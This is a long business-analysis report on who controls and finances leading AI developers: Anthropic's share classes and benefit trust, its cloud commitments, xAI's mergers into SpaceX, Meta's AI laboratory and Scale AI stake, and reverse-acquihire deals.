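The board has seven directors. The trust alone elects four of them, through its Class T share. The general vote fills the other three seats and decides almost all other shareholder matters. The Class F share has 50.1% of that vote, so the co-founders win whenever they agree, however many shares the public buys.

The co-founders decide by majority how to vote their Class F share. If no position wins a majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. For example, if the co-founders were deadlocked over a merger and 70% of the Class A votes supported it, 70% of the Class F votes would also count in favour. The share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven co-founders remain in the company that holds it. Until then, Anthropic cannot dilute the Class F votes by issuing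 new shares.

Each co-founder also has about 240 million ordinary shares, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Together, these shares make up nearly 13% of Anthropic, a little less than Google's stake. Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with less than 3% of the company between them but still 50.1% of the general vote.

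The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees, who have no financial interest in Anthropic. It had filled four of the seats by the listing. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. The others are Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on how many, and choose new trustees by majority vote.

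Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, as Microsoft did in Apple after investing $150 million in the then-struggling competitor in 1997. If Amazon or Google sells its Anthropic shares to an unrelated buyer, those shares become Class A shares and gain votes. The same 49.9% of the vote would then be divided among more shareholders.

### The case for this structure and the case against it

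Anthropic argues that a company building dangerous technology should not have to obey whoever buys its shares, because its directors may need to delay a product or fund safety research when shareholders would prefer a quick profit. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) accepts that Anthropic's governance structure could protect long-term research, but warns against leaving so much authority to a small group.

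Because of the trust, the co-founders' votes fill only three seats on Anthropic's board, whereas the founders of Alphabet and Meta can choose the whole board. The trustees could in principle elect directors who would dismiss Dario Amodei, and they would not lose their own money if the share price fell as a result. The trust has no end date, so it will still elect most of the directors after the co-founders have gone.

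Some evidence suggests that founder control does not hurt investors. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter on American technology companies that have listed since 1980. Over their first three years, companies with more than one class of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders can usually demand extra votes only when investors are very keen to buy, so the best companies may be more likely to have more than one class of share. The data also measure shareholder returns, which are a poor guide to whether Anthropic will act safely.

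Mowshowitz's criticism is more serious. He concludes from the filing that the co-founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which would make it a much weaker check on the people it is meant to supervise. The employees' Class E shares have no financial value and carry votes only on limited matters, so overruling the trust is probably one of their main uses. The trust is well protected against Amazon, Google and the stock market, but less so against the co-founders if the staff support them, as OpenAI's staff supported Sam Altman in November 2023. That episode leads Stokel-Walker (2026) to ask in *As Anthropic Goes Public* who at Anthropic could actually refuse when profit and the company's mission conflict.

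Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. The choice of trustees supports this view. All four have run or advised important institutions, but none made a career in AI safety, which Anthropic lists first among the kinds of expertise trustees should have. However, the trust's job is to choose directors, and a former central banker may judge people well without being able to evaluate an AI model.

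The trust has not always used its right to appoint a majority of the board. In early October 2026 one of its four seats was empty, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong. The trust's three appointees, the businessmen Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, made up half of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive could break a tie.

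Critics have also complained about secrecy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, called the trust opaque shortly before the prospectus came out, and loops noted that the agreement governing it was not public. This complaint is now partly out of date, because Anthropic filed the agreement with its prospectus on 26 October, along with the co-founders' agreement and many of its supplier contracts. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes the documents. But Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial contracts, including the revenue targets that release Google's money.

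Public shareholders have the least power of anyone except the holders of Class N. Anthropic warns them in the prospectus that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote, so they cannot correct the co-founders or the trust if either makes bad decisions.

### What Anthropic has promised to spend

Amazon and Google have much more influence as suppliers than as shareholders. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, and at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036. An earlier version of the prospectus listed the Google commitment as $114.5 billion.

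Anthropic owes these minimums "regardless of actual usage". If it had bought only $90 billion of services from Amazon by April 2036, it would generally have to pay the remaining $20 billion. It can end either contract only if the supplier commits a serious breach and does not fix it. But, as Sean (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, Anthropic pays as the capacity arrives, so Google and Amazon cannot collect the money without building the data centres.

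Spread evenly, the two commitments come to about $27 billion a year. That is about 40% of Anthropic's annual sales at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $16.8 billion. Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, and 55% of its revenue a year later. Growth this fast makes fixed commitments easier to bear, but they would become a serious burden if it stopped.

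Amazon and Google depend on these contracts much less than Anthropic does. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Anthropic's minimum spending equals about 4% of Alphabet's yearly revenue and 1.5% of Amazon's. Losing Anthropic would hurt their cloud businesses, but Anthropic could not run Claude without large amounts of rented compute.

Anthropic has reduced this dependence by using many suppliers. It has promised Microsoft at least $47 billion, rents compute from Elon Musk's SpaceX, and leases chips through Broadcom. Its commitments total roughly $900 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. It can also run Claude on Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips, which makes it easier to turn down a bad offer from any one of them. OpenAI, by contrast, could at one time use only Microsoft's cloud.

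Anthropic also no longer needs Amazon and Google much as investors. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand before the listing, and Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion of what the listing raised. It still needs both companies' chips, which are much scarcer than investors' money.

### Selling Claude through its rivals

Many businesses buy Claude through the cloud company they already use. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each run a marketplace where customers can add Claude to an existing account. The cloud company bills the customer, deducts a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic.

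Between January and September 2026, Anthropic earned roughly $15 billion through these marketplaces, about 44% of its revenue. The share rose from 11% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. It fell slightly in 2026, though revenue from the marketplaces kept growing.

Anthropic has not published the percentage that each cloud company keeps, but a rough estimate is possible. Its fees to these partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Bloomberg reporting that Lichtenberg cites. Total revenue in that half was $16.3 billion. If a little under half of it came through the marketplaces, the cloud companies kept at least a third of those sales. That would be considerably more than the 20% of revenue that OpenAI reportedly pays Microsoft, although Anthropic pays only on sales that the cloud companies handle.

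These fees also make Anthropic's revenue hard to compare with OpenAI's. Suppose a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud company, which keeps $30. Anthropic would record $100 of revenue and $30 of expenses, while OpenAI would record only the $70 it received, according to INDmoney's *Anthropic IPO Watch*. The profit is the same, but Anthropic's revenue looks over 40% larger.

The arrangement helps Anthropic. A bank that has approved Amazon as a supplier can start using Claude without a new security review or contract, and Anthropic needs fewer salespeople. But the customer has its account with Amazon, which also sells its own Nova models and, since April 2026, OpenAI's. Amazon could recommend those models instead, or charge Anthropic more to stay in the marketplace.

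### The conflicts of interest

Anthropic is unusually direct about these risks in its prospectus. It states that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that the resulting conflicts are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, has made a similar criticism.

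One of Anthropic's warnings is that running the marketplaces gives the cloud companies "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms across the platforms they operate". A company that sells Claude can see which customers buy it, how much they use and what discounts they get. Google could use this to price Gemini just below Claude for a particular customer. As suppliers of compute, the cloud companies may also learn about Anthropic's operations more generally. Even without an observer's seat on Anthropic's board, Amazon and Google can learn some of what an observer would.

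Another warning is that the cloud companies may allocate compute first to their own needs or to other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". Amazon has also invested in OpenAI, which now competes with Anthropic for Trainium chips. If Amazon cannot make enough chips for both, it will have to decide which company gets them first.

Companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, partly because shareholders may sue over a risk they left out. These warnings are so weak evidence that Amazon or Google has harmed Anthropic, and Zinner notes that having rights over Anthropic does not prove that a supplier has used them to pressure it. The warning about priority has better support. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2026 that DeepMind's frontier research came before cloud customers, which include Anthropic.

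Amazon and Google have strong reasons to treat Anthropic well, since each owns shares in it worth well over $100 billion. How far that restrains them depends on what they would gain by favouring their own products. If a decision by Google cost Anthropic $1 billion of profit, Google would bear only about $130 million of the loss as a shareholder. Any fees and cloud spending it lost as a result could easily exceed that amount. Google would benefit overall if it earned more from Gemini through the decision than it lost in these ways combined.

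Anthropic chose to give its partners non-voting shares, which also affects what the public can learn about them. The sections of a prospectus on principal shareholders and related parties cover holders of voting shares. Amazon and Google have none, so Anthropic's largest business relationships do not appear in those sections, Cape Fear Advisors found. Readers have to piece them together from the filing's risk warnings, accounts and attached contracts.

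## xAI inside SpaceX

Elon Musk controlled xAI, the social network X, which xAI bought in 2025, and SpaceX, which bought xAI in 2026. These deals therefore needed much less negotiation than Amazon and Google had with Anthropic's founders over their stakes in Anthropic. Musk has about 82% of the votes in SpaceX, which gives him firmer control of xAI than any founder has of OpenAI or Anthropic. xAI built its data centres to overtake its competitors, but now rents much of the capacity to two of them, Anthropic and Google.

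### Two mergers and a listing

xAI bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, on 28 March 2025 and paid in its own shares. Musk announced that the deal valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after subtracting $12 billion of debt. X's owners therefore received about 29% of the combined company. xAI got X's posts as training data and a large audience for its chatbot, Grok.

SpaceX bought the combined company on 2 February 2026, again with shares. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*, and the merged company at $1.25 trillion, according to Wealth Professional's *SpaceX begins launch sequence with historic IPO filing*. SpaceX was therefore valued at $1 trillion, and xAI's owners received a fifth of the merged company.

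Musk argued that AI would outgrow the electricity available on Earth and that SpaceX could put data centres in orbit. xAI also needed money more immediately. Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that SpaceX's AI business, which consists of xAI and X, lost $6.4 billion in 2025 and another $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026. SpaceX had a profitable satellite internet service, Starlink, and could raise far more from the public than xAI alone.

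SpaceX listed on Nasdaq on 12 June 2026. It sold shares at $135 each and raised about $86 billion, counting the extra shares its banks had an option to buy. At that price the company was worth almost $1.8 trillion, over 40% more than in February.

### One person on both sides

Musk was a shareholder, director and officer of both X and xAI before the mergers, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and he was already running SpaceX. The filing describes the mergers as transactions "between entities under common control". In an ordinary takeover, the buyer's managers want a low price and the seller's want a high one, but in these mergers Musk had the final say for both sides.

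Musk would have gained fairly little from a wrong price, because he owned similar shares of the two companies. Forbes estimated that he had 42% of SpaceX and 49% of xAI before they merged. If SpaceX was really worth $1 trillion but xAI only $150 billion, giving xAI's owners a fifth of the merged company would have cost SpaceX's other shareholders about $46 billion, and those who owned no xAI shares would have had no gain to offset their loss. xAI's other shareholders would have gained about $41 billion and Musk about $6 billion.

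Earlier share sales are the best evidence that SpaceX did not overpay. Investors including Nvidia had valued xAI at about $230 billion in a $20 billion funding round in January 2026. SpaceX had been valued at $800 billion in a sale of existing shares the previous month. On those figures, xAI's owners should have received 22% of the merged company, slightly more than they got. But the January price was not fully independent, because Musk's companies supplied a fifth of the money. Tesla, the car maker that Musk also runs, and SpaceX each invested $2 billion, according to Outlook Business' *SpaceX Likely to Merge with Elon Musk’s Tesla or xAI*.

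The price of X is harder to defend. By September 2024, the fund manager Fidelity had cut its valuation of its X shares by almost 80%. But days before the merger, the Financial Times reported that investors had traded X shares at a valuation of $44 billion, the amount Musk paid for the company in 2022. The valuation may have recovered because advertisers wanted to be on good terms with Musk after he joined the Trump administration, or because X owned part of xAI, but neither reason is much evidence of how good X's business was.

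SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about what SpaceX had left out of its filing on xAI. In May, it had asked the SEC to check the accuracy of SpaceX's financial disclosures and warned that the company's rules made it hard to hold managers accountable. Bloomberg noted that the group owned no SpaceX stock. The listing went ahead, but that did not settle whether the merger was fair, because the SEC checks whether a company has disclosed enough and does not judge its prices.

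SpaceX promised a new policy under which its audit committee would review deals with insiders, and no committee member could vote on a deal in which they had an interest. SpaceX adopted the policy only with its listing, after both mergers were complete, which was too late for it to be a useful safeguard for them. The policy also approves some kinds of transaction in advance.

Some of SpaceX's directors have had financial ties to xAI too. One of them, Antonio Gracias, runs Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm that leases computing equipment to xAI under three contracts worth $20.2 billion in total. SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments. Valor's funds also own 6.7% of SpaceX's Class A shares, the class the public can buy.

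Courts have examined an earlier deal between two of Musk's companies. In 2016, Tesla paid $2.6 billion for SolarCity, a solar company of which Musk was chairman and the largest shareholder. A Delaware judge later found that Musk had been too involved in the process but that the price was fair. SpaceX moved its registration from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so the SolarCity ruling would not bind a court hearing a case about xAI. Courts may have to examine another such deal, because Musk has reportedly discussed merging SpaceX with Tesla. Semafor reported that the merger would be his fourth billion-dollar deal between companies he controls.

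### Musk's votes and shares

SpaceX has issued two classes of voting shares. Class A shares have one vote each, and Class B shares, nearly all of which Musk owns, have ten. After the listing, Musk had 82.3% of the votes and about 46% of the shares, calculated from the share counts in SpaceX's filing. SpaceX's documents also give higher figures for his share of the votes, including 84.4%, which counts shares he has an option to buy but has not bought.

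His 46% of the equity includes 1.3 billion shares that he can already vote but will own outright only if SpaceX meets performance targets and other conditions. Without those shares, he has about 40%. They carry a fifth of all the votes, but he would still have control without them, with about 78% of the remaining votes.

Class B shareholders also elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which is five on a board of eight. Nobody can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director without a majority of the Class B votes, and he has more than 90% of those. When he sells a Class B share, it generally becomes a Class A share, so selling quickly reduces his share of the general vote. But he could reduce his stake to less than 4% of the company and still choose most of the board, provided he kept just over half of the Class B shares.

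Musk can exercise control without anyone else's agreement, whereas founder control at Alphabet and Anthropic depends on several people agreeing. xAI began in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada but had dropped that status by May 2024, as CNBC later reported. At the time, Musk was accusing OpenAI in a lawsuit of abandoning its charitable purpose.

### Tesla's small stake

Tesla's $2 billion investment in xAI became SpaceX shares at the merger, according to The Deep Dive's *Elon Musk Floats SpaceX-Tesla Merger With Colleagues Ahead of IPO Week*. Tesla held 19 million shares at the listing, about 0.14% of SpaceX, worth $2.6 billion at the offer price.

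Tesla's shareholders had not clearly approved the investment. In a non-binding vote in November 2025, shareholders cast more votes for investing in xAI than against, but so many abstained that the proposal fell short of a majority under Tesla's rules. Tesla's board invested anyway two months later. Some shareholders had sued Musk in 2024, arguing that he had harmed Tesla by starting xAI. That year, CNBC reported that he had told Nvidia to send chips reserved for Tesla to X and xAI instead. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to switch them on.

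Tesla also sells to xAI, which bought $506 million of goods and services from it in 2025 and $303 million in the first four months of 2026. These were mostly Megapacks, the large batteries that steady a data centre's power supply. Tesla paid xAI only about $2 million in 2025. These sums are small for both companies. The larger conflict is over Musk's time and which company gets scarce chips and engineers. Musk has a stronger financial reason to favour SpaceX, since he owned only about 20% of Tesla in late 2025.

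### Alphabet's accidental stake in a rival

Google invested in SpaceX in January 2015, eight years before xAI existed. It joined Fidelity in a $1 billion round that valued the company at $10 billion, according to Osipov, and reportedly supplied about $900 million of that round. At the time, SpaceX launched rockets and was planning a satellite network, neither of which competed with Google's main products.

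Google still owned 6.11% of SpaceX at the end of 2025, according to an Alaska filing cited in Bloomberg's *Alphabet Poised for $100 Billion Windfall on SpaceX Investment* (2026). Alaska requires companies to name their largest holders. The merger gave a fifth of SpaceX to xAI's owners, which would have diluted Google's stake to 4.9%. The new shares sold in June would have reduced it further, to roughly 4.7%. In exchange for the first dilution, Google acquired an indirect share of xAI worth about $12 billion at the merger price, which made it part owner of a competitor to Gemini.

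Alphabet valued its whole SpaceX stake at $94.1 billion in July 2026, about a hundred times what it reportedly paid in 2015. Tolomia (2026) reported in *Google disclosed a $94 billion SpaceX stake* that about $80 billion of the shares were subject to short-term restrictions on selling, and that the other $14.1 billion were locked up through the third quarter of 2027.

Google's stake of less than 5% gives it little power against Musk's 82% of the votes, but Donald Harrison, who runs Google's global partnerships and corporate development, has been on SpaceX's board since 2015. According to Business Reporter, the board considered Google's investment in SpaceX and its business with the company, and still classes Harrison as independent. He can therefore learn about the plans of a company that competes with Google's Gemini, unless he leaves the room when the board discusses AI. Google also has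 a stake in Anthropic, so it now owns part of two of its main American rivals.

### Renting to competitors

In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic computing capacity at Colossus, the data centre xAI opened in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024, and at its larger successor, Colossus II. Anthropic pays lower fees for the first two months, then $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. The total is nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

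Google signed a similar contract in June for about 110,000 Nvidia chips, plus processors and memory. It pays $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, which is about $30 billion in total, or $11.50 an hour for each chip. Nvidia's older H100 chips rented for roughly $2 to $3 an hour in late 2025, so SpaceX's price seems high even allowing for faster chips. Google has its own chips but needed what it called bridge capacity to meet demand for Gemini Enterprise, according to The Next Web's *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month for AI compute*.

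SpaceX has also rented part of Colossus II to Reflection, a start-up that develops open-source models. Reflection pays $150 million a month from July 2026 through 2029, as Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports.

The two larger contracts are much easier to leave than their totals suggest. Either party can end Anthropic's "upon 90 days' notice", according to the SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026), so Anthropic can count on its chips, and SpaceX on its money, for only about three months at a time. Three months of fees come to $3.75 billion, less than a tenth of the $45 billion total.

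Google had more protection at the start. According to Verdict, if SpaceX had not supplied all the chips by 30 September, Google could have cancelled after a one-month grace period or accepted fewer chips for a lower fee. After 31 December 2026, either company can leave on 90 days' notice, so the contract could end by the spring of 2027. Google would by then have paid about $5.5 billion at the full rate.

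In its second-quarter results, SpaceX (2026) reported $14.1 billion of contracted sales from its cloud deals, but the three customers' monthly fees would total about $80 billion over the full terms. The lower figure presumably leaves out most of the months that customers can still cancel, and is a better guide to what SpaceX can count on.

The short notice is riskier for Anthropic than for Google. Anthropic pays SpaceX $15 billion a year, more than the average of $11 billion a year it has promised Amazon. Musk could take back the Colossus chips without giving a reason, and Anthropic would struggle to replace them in 90 days while compute is so scarce. But the short notice also lets Anthropic stop paying SpaceX soon after it finds cheaper compute.

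### Why xAI had chips to spare

In June, a briefing in The Information's *SpaceX's CFO Is the Quiet VIP of a Wild IPO* said that SpaceX was renting out compute because xAI's model development had "faltered". Half of xAI's twelve founders had left by mid-February. SpaceX, however, said that it had enough chips for both training and rentals, and that it was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus II while renting out other capacity.

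A shortage of customers probably explains more than either account. SpaceX's AI business had $2.56 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026. One unnamed customer, apparently Anthropic, accounted for 19.5% of the whole company's revenue, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. That is about $1.5 billion, so Grok, X's advertising and everything else in the AI business brought in only about $1 billion. Anthropic had many times that revenue and was short of chips. The same chip could earn much more running Claude than running Grok, and SpaceX could collect part of the difference as rent.

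The rent has greatly improved the business's finances. Gerut (2026) reported in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.56 billion in the third quarter and overtook Starlink's. At the contract rate, Anthropic accounted for about half of that AI revenue. SpaceX made an operating profit of $2.79 billion, of which Starlink and related services earned $2.37 billion. The AI business had lost $1.26 billion the quarter before, so it must have either made a profit or come much closer to breaking even.

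xAI is still in the race. Grok 4.5 came out in July, after The Information's verdict, and Grok 4.6 was near the top of the rankings at the start of September. SpaceX also agreed to pay $60 billion for Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool and could bring Grok the business customers it lacks. xAI seems to have good models but too few users. Anthropic's rent now helps pay for Grok 5, and the 90-day clause lets Musk reclaim the chips if Grok becomes popular enough to need them.

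However, SpaceX's capital spending across all its businesses was $19.6 billion in the third quarter, about three times what Anthropic and Google together pay in rent each quarter at their full rates. If Anthropic left, SpaceX would lose about a quarter of its revenue within three months and have to find another tenant, most likely another competitor, or enough work for Grok to fill the space.

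## Meta's laboratory, and hiring a start-up's staff instead of buying it

Meta owns its AI laboratory outright, and Mark Zuckerberg can outvote all of Meta's other shareholders combined, as Elon Musk can at SpaceX. Advertising pays for the laboratory's chips and data centres, so Meta has not had to sell part of the laboratory to a cloud provider. In 2025 Meta had neither a leading model nor enough people who could build one. It paid more than $14 billion for 49% of the start-up Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive as part of the deal.

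### Zuckerberg's votes

Meta's Class B shares carry ten votes each, like those of Alphabet and SpaceX. Zuckerberg controlled 99.8% of them in April 2026, which gave him 60.8% of all votes, according to Meta's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026). His shares entitle him to only about 13% of Meta's profits. Shares he sells would generally lose their extra votes, but on the April figures he could sell about 110 million of his 342 million shares and keep a majority of the votes with only 9% of the company.

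At the annual meeting in May 2026, a proposal to end this arrangement received 26.5% of the vote, according to *Meta AGM Results*. Other shareholders had at most 39.2% of the votes, so at least two thirds of the votes they cast must have been in favour. Meta's directors opposed the proposal, arguing that the two share classes let directors and managers focus on the long term. Railpen's *Pre-declaration* (2026), a statement from the investment manager for Britain's railway pensions, cites research finding that any early advantages of such structures fade quickly.

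Zuckerberg's control of Meta has let him keep funding Reality Labs, its virtual-reality and smart-glasses division, through years of losses. The division accounted for 18% of the company's costs in 2025, or about $21 billion. He can be just as patient with AI. Eleven of Meta's twelve directors are formally independent of the company and could object if he is wrong, but he has enough votes to replace them all.

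### The 2025 overhaul and the Muse models

Meta used to be best known in AI for Llama, a family of models with downloadable weights. Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025, and Zuckerberg began personally recruiting researchers from OpenAI, Google and other competitors, reportedly offering some of them more than $100 million. At the end of June he combined Meta's AI teams into Meta Superintelligence Labs and put Alexandr Wang, until then the head of Scale AI, in charge. In August Meta divided the laboratory into four groups, for frontier models, long-term research, products and infrastructure.

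The new laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, followed by Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, in October. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) claims state-of-the-art results for AI agents that handle personal and professional tasks. *Meta says it's caught up to the frontier* (Bell, 2026) reported the company's broader claim on the same day. Independent tests only partly support that broader claim. Muse Wonder nearly matches Anthropic's best model on office work but is well behind it on the broader Intelligence Index.

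Meta has also become less open. It sells Muse Wonder through an API and a coding tool, and offers the Full version only to the tool's subscribers. However, The Information (2026) reported in August that Meta planned to release the weights of an older model, Muse Spark 1.2.

The overhaul has been hard on Meta's staff. In spring 2026 the company cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, and moved another 7,000 people, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). Stan's *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (2026) described a 6,500-person unit in which Meta had assigned skilled engineers to label training data. Meta's chief technology officer called that reorganisation "atrocious".

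### Meta's ties to other developers

Meta is not known to own shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or SpaceX. It does appear to have a stake in another rival, Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI. Siegler's *Collect Them All (AI Edition)* lists Meta, Google and Nvidia among its investors. According to press reports in 2025, Sutskever refused to sell the company to Meta, which then hired the start-up's chief executive, Daniel Gross, and agreed to buy part of a venture fund that Gross ran with the investor Nat Friedman. Meta's stake probably came through that fund and is likely to be small.

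Meta rents compute from a rival. In August 2025 it signed a six-year contract with Google Cloud worth more than $10 billion, as McLaughlin and Huang first reported in *Meta Signs $10 Billion-Plus Cloud Deal With Google*. It was already using Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, according to ETCentric's *Meta Secures $10 Billion Deal with Google Cloud for AI Efforts* (2025). The Google contract averages about $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue. Meta trained Muse Wonder in its own Prometheus data centre, so losing Google's servers would probably be only an inconvenience.

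### The Scale AI deal

Scale AI supplied training data to most of the leading developers. Its contractors labelled images, wrote example answers and corrected AI systems' mistakes. In June 2025 Meta bought a 49% non-voting stake in the company. Wilson Sonsini (2025), Scale's law firm, put the price at $14.35 billion, though news reports gave figures of up to $15 billion. The deal valued Scale at more than $29 billion, about twice its value a year earlier.

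Most or all of the money went to Scale's owners. Scale promised to distribute the proceeds to its shareholders and to staff who had worked there long enough to earn their shares, and all of them kept a stake in the company. If Meta bought only new shares and Scale paid out the full $14.35 billion, someone who had owned 1% of Scale would have received about $143 million in cash and kept 0.51% of the company, worth another $149 million at the deal's price.

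Meta also got priority access to Scale's data operations, according to *Meta Befriends Scale AI*. Wang moved to Meta with several colleagues and runs its AI laboratory, but he kept his seat on Scale's board. Meta itself has no votes at Scale. The Decoder's *Meta invests $14B in Scale AI, acquires 49% stake* (2025) cites a CNBC report that Meta chose this structure to avoid the regulatory risks of a full takeover.

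Scale's other large customers had good reason to worry, because a developer that orders training data has to explain what it wants its next model to learn, which reveals the current model's weaknesses. Reuters reported within days that Google, Scale's largest customer, had planned to spend about $200 million with it that year and now intended to leave. OpenAI confirmed that it was ending its work with Scale, but said it had started to do so before the deal. Particle.news' *Meta Finalizes $14.8 Billion Scale AI Investment, Wang to Head Superintelligence Effort* lists Microsoft among the companies moving away. Scale promised to protect its customers' data, and there is no public evidence that Meta saw any of it.

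Scale cut 14% of its staff a month later. In July 2026 it hired Francis deSouza, a former Google Cloud executive, as chief executive. Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, describes this as a sign that Scale was turning towards ordinary businesses. In December it cut dozens more jobs in the team that serves AI laboratories, but said it was still investing in that business. Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, still names OpenAI and Google among the laboratories the team serves, so either they never left completely or they have come back for some work. Even so, Meta's shares are probably worth less than it paid, because part of Scale's value had come from serving all the leading developers.

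### Licensing the technology and hiring the team

Meta's deal with Scale is a variation on a method large technology companies have used since 2024. The buyer pays a start-up for a licence to its technology and hires its leaders and many of its researchers. The start-up passes much of the fee on to its investors, then continues under the remaining staff. These deals are called reverse acquihires, after "acquihire", the industry's word for buying a company mainly for its staff. Unlike most buyers, Meta paid for shares instead of a licence.

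The terms in this table come largely from press reports, because the companies announced few of them.

| Deal | Price | Who moved | What was left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | About $650 million | Co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, with most of about 70 staff | A company selling AI tools to businesses, under a new chief executive |
| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | About $330 million | Chief executive David Luan, other co-founders and about two thirds of the staff | A small team working on software that automates office tasks |
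| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | About $2.7 billion | Founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, with about 30 of 130 staff | A popular chatbot service and most of its staff |
| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | About $20 billion | Founder Jonathan Ross, president Sunny Madra and most of the staff | A cloud business running on Groq's chips |
| Nvidia and Poolside, August 2026 | $6 billion, plus $1 billion for new shares | Job offers to 109 staff; the three founders stayed | A developer of AI models for programming |

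Inflection had raised about $1.5 billion to build a chatbot to rival ChatGPT, but after the deal it stopped trying to compete at the frontier. Character.AI kept its users but largely gave up training its own large models. Character.AI went bankrupt in October 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. In December it announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to a court's approval. Google had paid more than 80 times as much two years earlier, mainly to bring back Shazeer, one of the inventors of the design behind modern language models.

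The Groq deal is the most important of the recent ones because of its size and because Groq competed directly with Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips. Groq (which has no connection with xAI's Grok) designs chips for inference, the work of running a trained model. The $20 billion figure came from one of Groq's investors and was nearly three times Groq's valuation before the deal, about $7 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Groq deal* (2025). Investors valued what remained of Groq at $3.5 billion in August 2026, in a funding round that Nvidia joined.

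### What investors and staff receive

Investors' returns have varied. Inflection's investors reportedly got back between 1.1 and 1.5 times what they had put in, and Adept's roughly broke even. Character.AI's investors were paid at 2.5 times the company's previous valuation. *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (Dina, 2026) reports that Poolside told its investors it would distribute the whole $6 billion to them by the end of 2027. They also keep their shares, which Nvidia's separate investment valued at $12 billion.

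In an ordinary takeover, every shareholder is entitled to a share of the price. When a buyer hires a start-up's staff instead, those who move usually do well, but what the others receive depends on what the buyer and the founders negotiate. In July 2025 Google paid about $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, a maker of AI coding tools, and hired its chief executive and about 40 others. More than 200 employees stayed behind, and many of them expected to get little or nothing. Three days later another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of Windsurf and agreed to give all of the remaining employees a payout. Groq's staff reportedly had better terms, because those who stayed were also paid for their vested shares.

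### Why buyers prefer it, and whether it avoids merger review

The main attraction of hiring a start-up's staff instead of buying it is probably speed. American law requires companies to report large purchases of voting shares or assets in advance and wait while the authorities review them. Hiring people, buying non-voting shares or taking a non-exclusive licence generally does not count as such a purchase. A buyer can therefore have the researchers at work within days, whereas a contested takeover might take a year and still fail.

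The hiring company can also choose which people it wants and leave behind unwanted products, debts and legal problems. It does not always avoid the legal problems, though. Families who sued Character.AI also sued Google.

Critics, including some American lawmakers, argue that these deals are effectively takeovers and that companies use them to bypass merger review. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, wrote that the non-exclusive licence in Nvidia's deal with Groq might "keep the fiction of competition alive", according to IEEE ComSoc's *Groq and Nvidia in non-exclusive AI Inference technology licensing agreement*. The US Justice Department has been examining whether Nvidia designed the deal to avoid review.

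The companies reply that nobody has bought anything that would need approval. Microsoft argued in 2024 that hiring talent was a common business practice that helped competition. Poolside told its investors that its deal was "not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire". Nvidia called Groq's story "a prime example of the American system working as designed" (Stanciuc, 2026, *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*). Nvidia can also point out that Groq still exists, may license its technology to others and cannot stop its engineers from working elsewhere.

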